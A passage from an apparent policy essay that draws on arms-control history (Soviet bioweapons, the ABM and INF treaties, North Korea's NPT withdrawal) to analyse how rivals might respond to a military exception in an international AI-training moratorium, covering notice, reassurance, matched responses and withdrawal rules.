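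The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes how Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, and its reserve plants could have started producing thousands of tonnes of agents within a year of an order.

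The Soviet Union may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. After 1969, a double agent working for the FBI and the US Army told Soviet intelligence that the American programme was continuing in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that this deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports the book's contention that the Soviets appear to have made more anthrax because of a false belief about American production. But Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention.

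If he is right, the stag hunt describes Soviet policy poorly, because Soviet leaders wanted the weapons whatever the United States did. But if the book's suggestion about anthrax is right, false beliefs still made the violation larger.

The American and British response to the Soviet biological weapons programme is more encouraging. After a Soviet laboratory director defected in 1989, the two governments raised the programme with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times in little more than a year. They did not restart their own programmes. Both had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so they could keep complying with the ban even though the Soviet Union did not. But the pressure achieved little at first, and Russia did not admit the violation until 1992.

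### The secret American projects

In September 2001, Miller and colleagues revealed that the United States had been testing the limits of the Biological Weapons Convention. The CIA had built and tested a fuseless model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts and planned to create a more potent strain of anthrax to test its vaccine. Officials said the bomb and the factory had used only harmless substitutes for germs.

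The anthrax project shows how one country's research can prompt another's without either intending an attack. Russian scientists made the strain first and described the work as peaceful. The Pentagon asked Russia for a sample, failed to get one and decided to make its own. At a briefing that month, a Pentagon spokeswoman called the American work defensive but spoke of "concerns" about Russia's (transcript in Federation of American Scientists, 2001).

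Even American officials disagreed about the projects. CIA lawyers approved the bomb because its purpose was defensive, while a State Department official argued that the convention banned even a partial model. President Clinton was never briefed, and the White House did not know the full extent of the work. State B therefore should not assume that State A's leaders carefully decided to invoke the exception, since they may know little about what their agency is doing.

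Other governments reacted mildly. In *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, Brugger quotes a European official who feared the projects would make it "much easier for others" to claim their own work was legitimate. No government is known to have started a weapons programme in response. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, told Brugger that marginal violations rarely become big issues unless somebody takes them up for unrelated reasons. The attacks of 11 September, a week after the report, also gave American allies a reason to stay quiet.

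### The end of the missile treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted a purely defensive weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against long-range missiles, because each expected the other to answer a defence with more missiles. State B could make the same argument against a model that closed off State B's hidden access to State A's networks.

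President Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. The Arms Control Association reported that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan feared an arms race, while China merely hoped that Washington would consider other countries' opinions. Boese (2002), in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*, found that Russia did little in response. It said it was no longer bound by START II, which had never come into force. Its defence minister called the American defences "virtual" and saw no need for an immediate response.

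In March 2018 President Putin announced several new nuclear weapons designed to overcome missile defences and, according to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*, presented them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. Putin had an interest in blaming Washington, and Russia might have developed some of these weapons anyway. Still, Russia's calm reaction in 2002 was a poor guide to the long-term effect. Russia also had time to wait because an American defence was years away, whereas State A's model could be ready within a week.

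The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how a state can abandon a ban when it believes its rival is breaking it. The treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. In 2019 it concluded that it was the only party complying and left, and Russia suspended its own participation.

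Neither side immediately did everything that the end of the treaty allowed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Putin warns U.S. against deploying missiles in Europe* (2019) describes Putin's threat to answer new American missiles with Russian ones that would reach their targets just as fast. Because the threat was conditional on American deployment, it gave Washington a reason to hold back. But the United States said Russia had already deployed the forbidden missile, so Putin was offering less restraint than it appeared.

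### North Korea's two withdrawals

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving. It claimed that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993, so its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

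The notice period worked the first time because it gave diplomats three months to negotiate. It failed the second time partly because the treaty doesn't specify what happens when a state suspends its notice. A moratorium should require a state that suspends its notice to serve the full period again if it renews it.

Finke found that North Korea is the only member to have used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control* counts 190 countries in the treaty. South Korea and Japan had the strongest reasons to build nuclear weapons in response, but both are allies of the United States, which promises to defend them. The alliance made it less dangerous for them to go without nuclear weapons while North Korea pursued them.

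These cases suggest that one state's violation or withdrawal does not usually lead other states to follow. But the states that held back had nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, and the new threat usually took years to develop. State B might have the same protection against invasion, but nuclear weapons are a less credible deterrent against a cyberattack that nobody can trace. These cases are therefore only weak evidence that State B would hold back.

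### Talking before training starts

The model clause requires notice but no meeting. Negotiators could add a duty to consult during the 30 days, so that State B could ask questions and State A offer reassurance before training begins. Frequent notices can become routine. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 10,000 notices under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration* (2026). Even so, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after relations broke down over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

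Promises alone would do little to raise State B's estimate of 0.6, because an insincere government can make them too. State A needs to do something that would weaken any attack it was planning. It could report the weaknesses it finds in widely used software to the companies that make the software. State B uses much of the same software, so it would get the same repairs, and State A could no longer exploit those weaknesses. The agency would not have to hand over the model or reveal anything about its own networks.

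Suppose State B thinks a sincere State A would be 90% likely to disclose its findings, and an insincere one 50% likely. Disclosure would then raise p from 0.6 to about 0.73, above the two-thirds State B requires. State B would still not know whether State A had kept the most useful weaknesses to itself. The agency should also start by disclosing weaknesses it already knows, because State B has to decide how to respond before the new model exists.

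A hotline would help with misunderstandings after training. The US-China incident channel announced in 2026 might serve, although neither government has said it covers exempt training. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes a proposal by a Fudan University researcher for a dedicated military line. A defensive AI system might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. State A could use such a line to explain what its model was doing, but State B would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

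### Matched and temporary responses

If State B is not reassured, it could invoke the exception for a run of the same size and stop when State A stops. This would deny State A a lasting advantage and show that State B would rather return to joint restraint. It would also produce a second dangerous model, so State B should first consider milder steps, such as suspending chip exports to State A or demanding more inspections.

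Matching is stable only if the responses do not grow. Starting from State A's run of 5×10^24 FLOP, if each state answered the other's last run with one half as large, the total would never exceed 10^25 FLOP. If each answered with a run 20% larger, the first ten runs would total about 1.3×10^26 FLOP. The second pattern is plausible because cautious planners assume the worst about a site they cannot see into.

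A moratorium could prevent escalation by prohibiting any response larger than the original run and any response to a response. If only one rival responded, total exempt training would then be at most twice the original run. With five states, however, four could each claim the right to match the first state's run, so the limit on total exempt training would have to include responses.

### Threats to disable the site

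State B could threaten to disable the exempt site with a cyberattack or a missile. The threat might deter State A from using the exception as cover for a larger project. The MIRI draft allows such measures as a last resort against unauthorised development, but using them against a lawful training run would violate the moratorium.

The threat would be most dangerous when training is fast. State B would have less than six days to decide whether to strike a 10,000-chip site, and its intelligence might be wrong. State A would have invoked the exception because it feared an attack on its networks, so a cyberattack on the site would look like the start of the attack it expected. If both states had nuclear weapons, neither could be confident that the fighting would not escalate.

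Jervis warns that coercion can also convince its target that the coercing state is the aggressor. State A might then move its chips underground or stop declaring its runs, leaving State B knowing less than before.

It would be safer for the members to agree on a way to stop each other's training. Finke describes proposals in which they hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. State B could then stop the chips without damaging anything, and the members could restart them after talks. But the technology is not ready, and State A's agency would be very unlikely to give its rival a switch that could stop an urgent defence project. It might accept one that worked only on training and left its finished models running.

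### Withdrawal with notice

A state that cannot get what it needs from the exception may leave the moratorium. Finke surveyed how comparable agreements end and found that most let a member withdraw after a period of notice. The table adds the INF Treaty and the MIRI draft, and compares each period with the time State A's original site would need for its run:

| Agreement | Notice | Who has given notice | Six-day runs in that time |
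| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea | 15 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody | 15 |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | Not in force | 20 |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | United States | 30 |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | United States | 30 |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | Not in force | 60 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan | 120 |

Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, members could withdraw in time to stay ahead of it. Four months is reasonable for a threat from outside, but it offers little protection against a member like State A, which already has the chips and would not need to build anything.

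The rules that apply during the notice period matter more than its length. All the limits should stay in force, the departing state's chips should remain under inspection, and the state should lose its right to invoke the exception. Otherwise, State A could announce its departure and spend the notice period training under the exception while its rivals were still bound. Scher and colleagues would make leaving difficult, partly because they fear that one withdrawal would lead to others.

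Under the Washington Naval Treaty, one member's withdrawal ended the treaty for all. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. A moratorium should instead stay in force for the remaining members and require them to meet promptly, so that each can learn what the others intend before deciding whether to leave.

Negotiators could also restrict when a state may withdraw. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a member fighting a war when its notice expires remains bound until the war ends. A similar rule for AI would prevent a rush to train during a conflict, but a state under attack might ignore it.

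Making it harder to leave the moratorium also makes the military exception more important. If State A can lawfully train a limited cyber-defence model, it has less reason to withdraw, and its rivals still have a cap, a declaration and inspectors at its other sites. Withdrawal would end all three, and State B's estimate of the chance that State A will refrain would probably fall far below 0.6.
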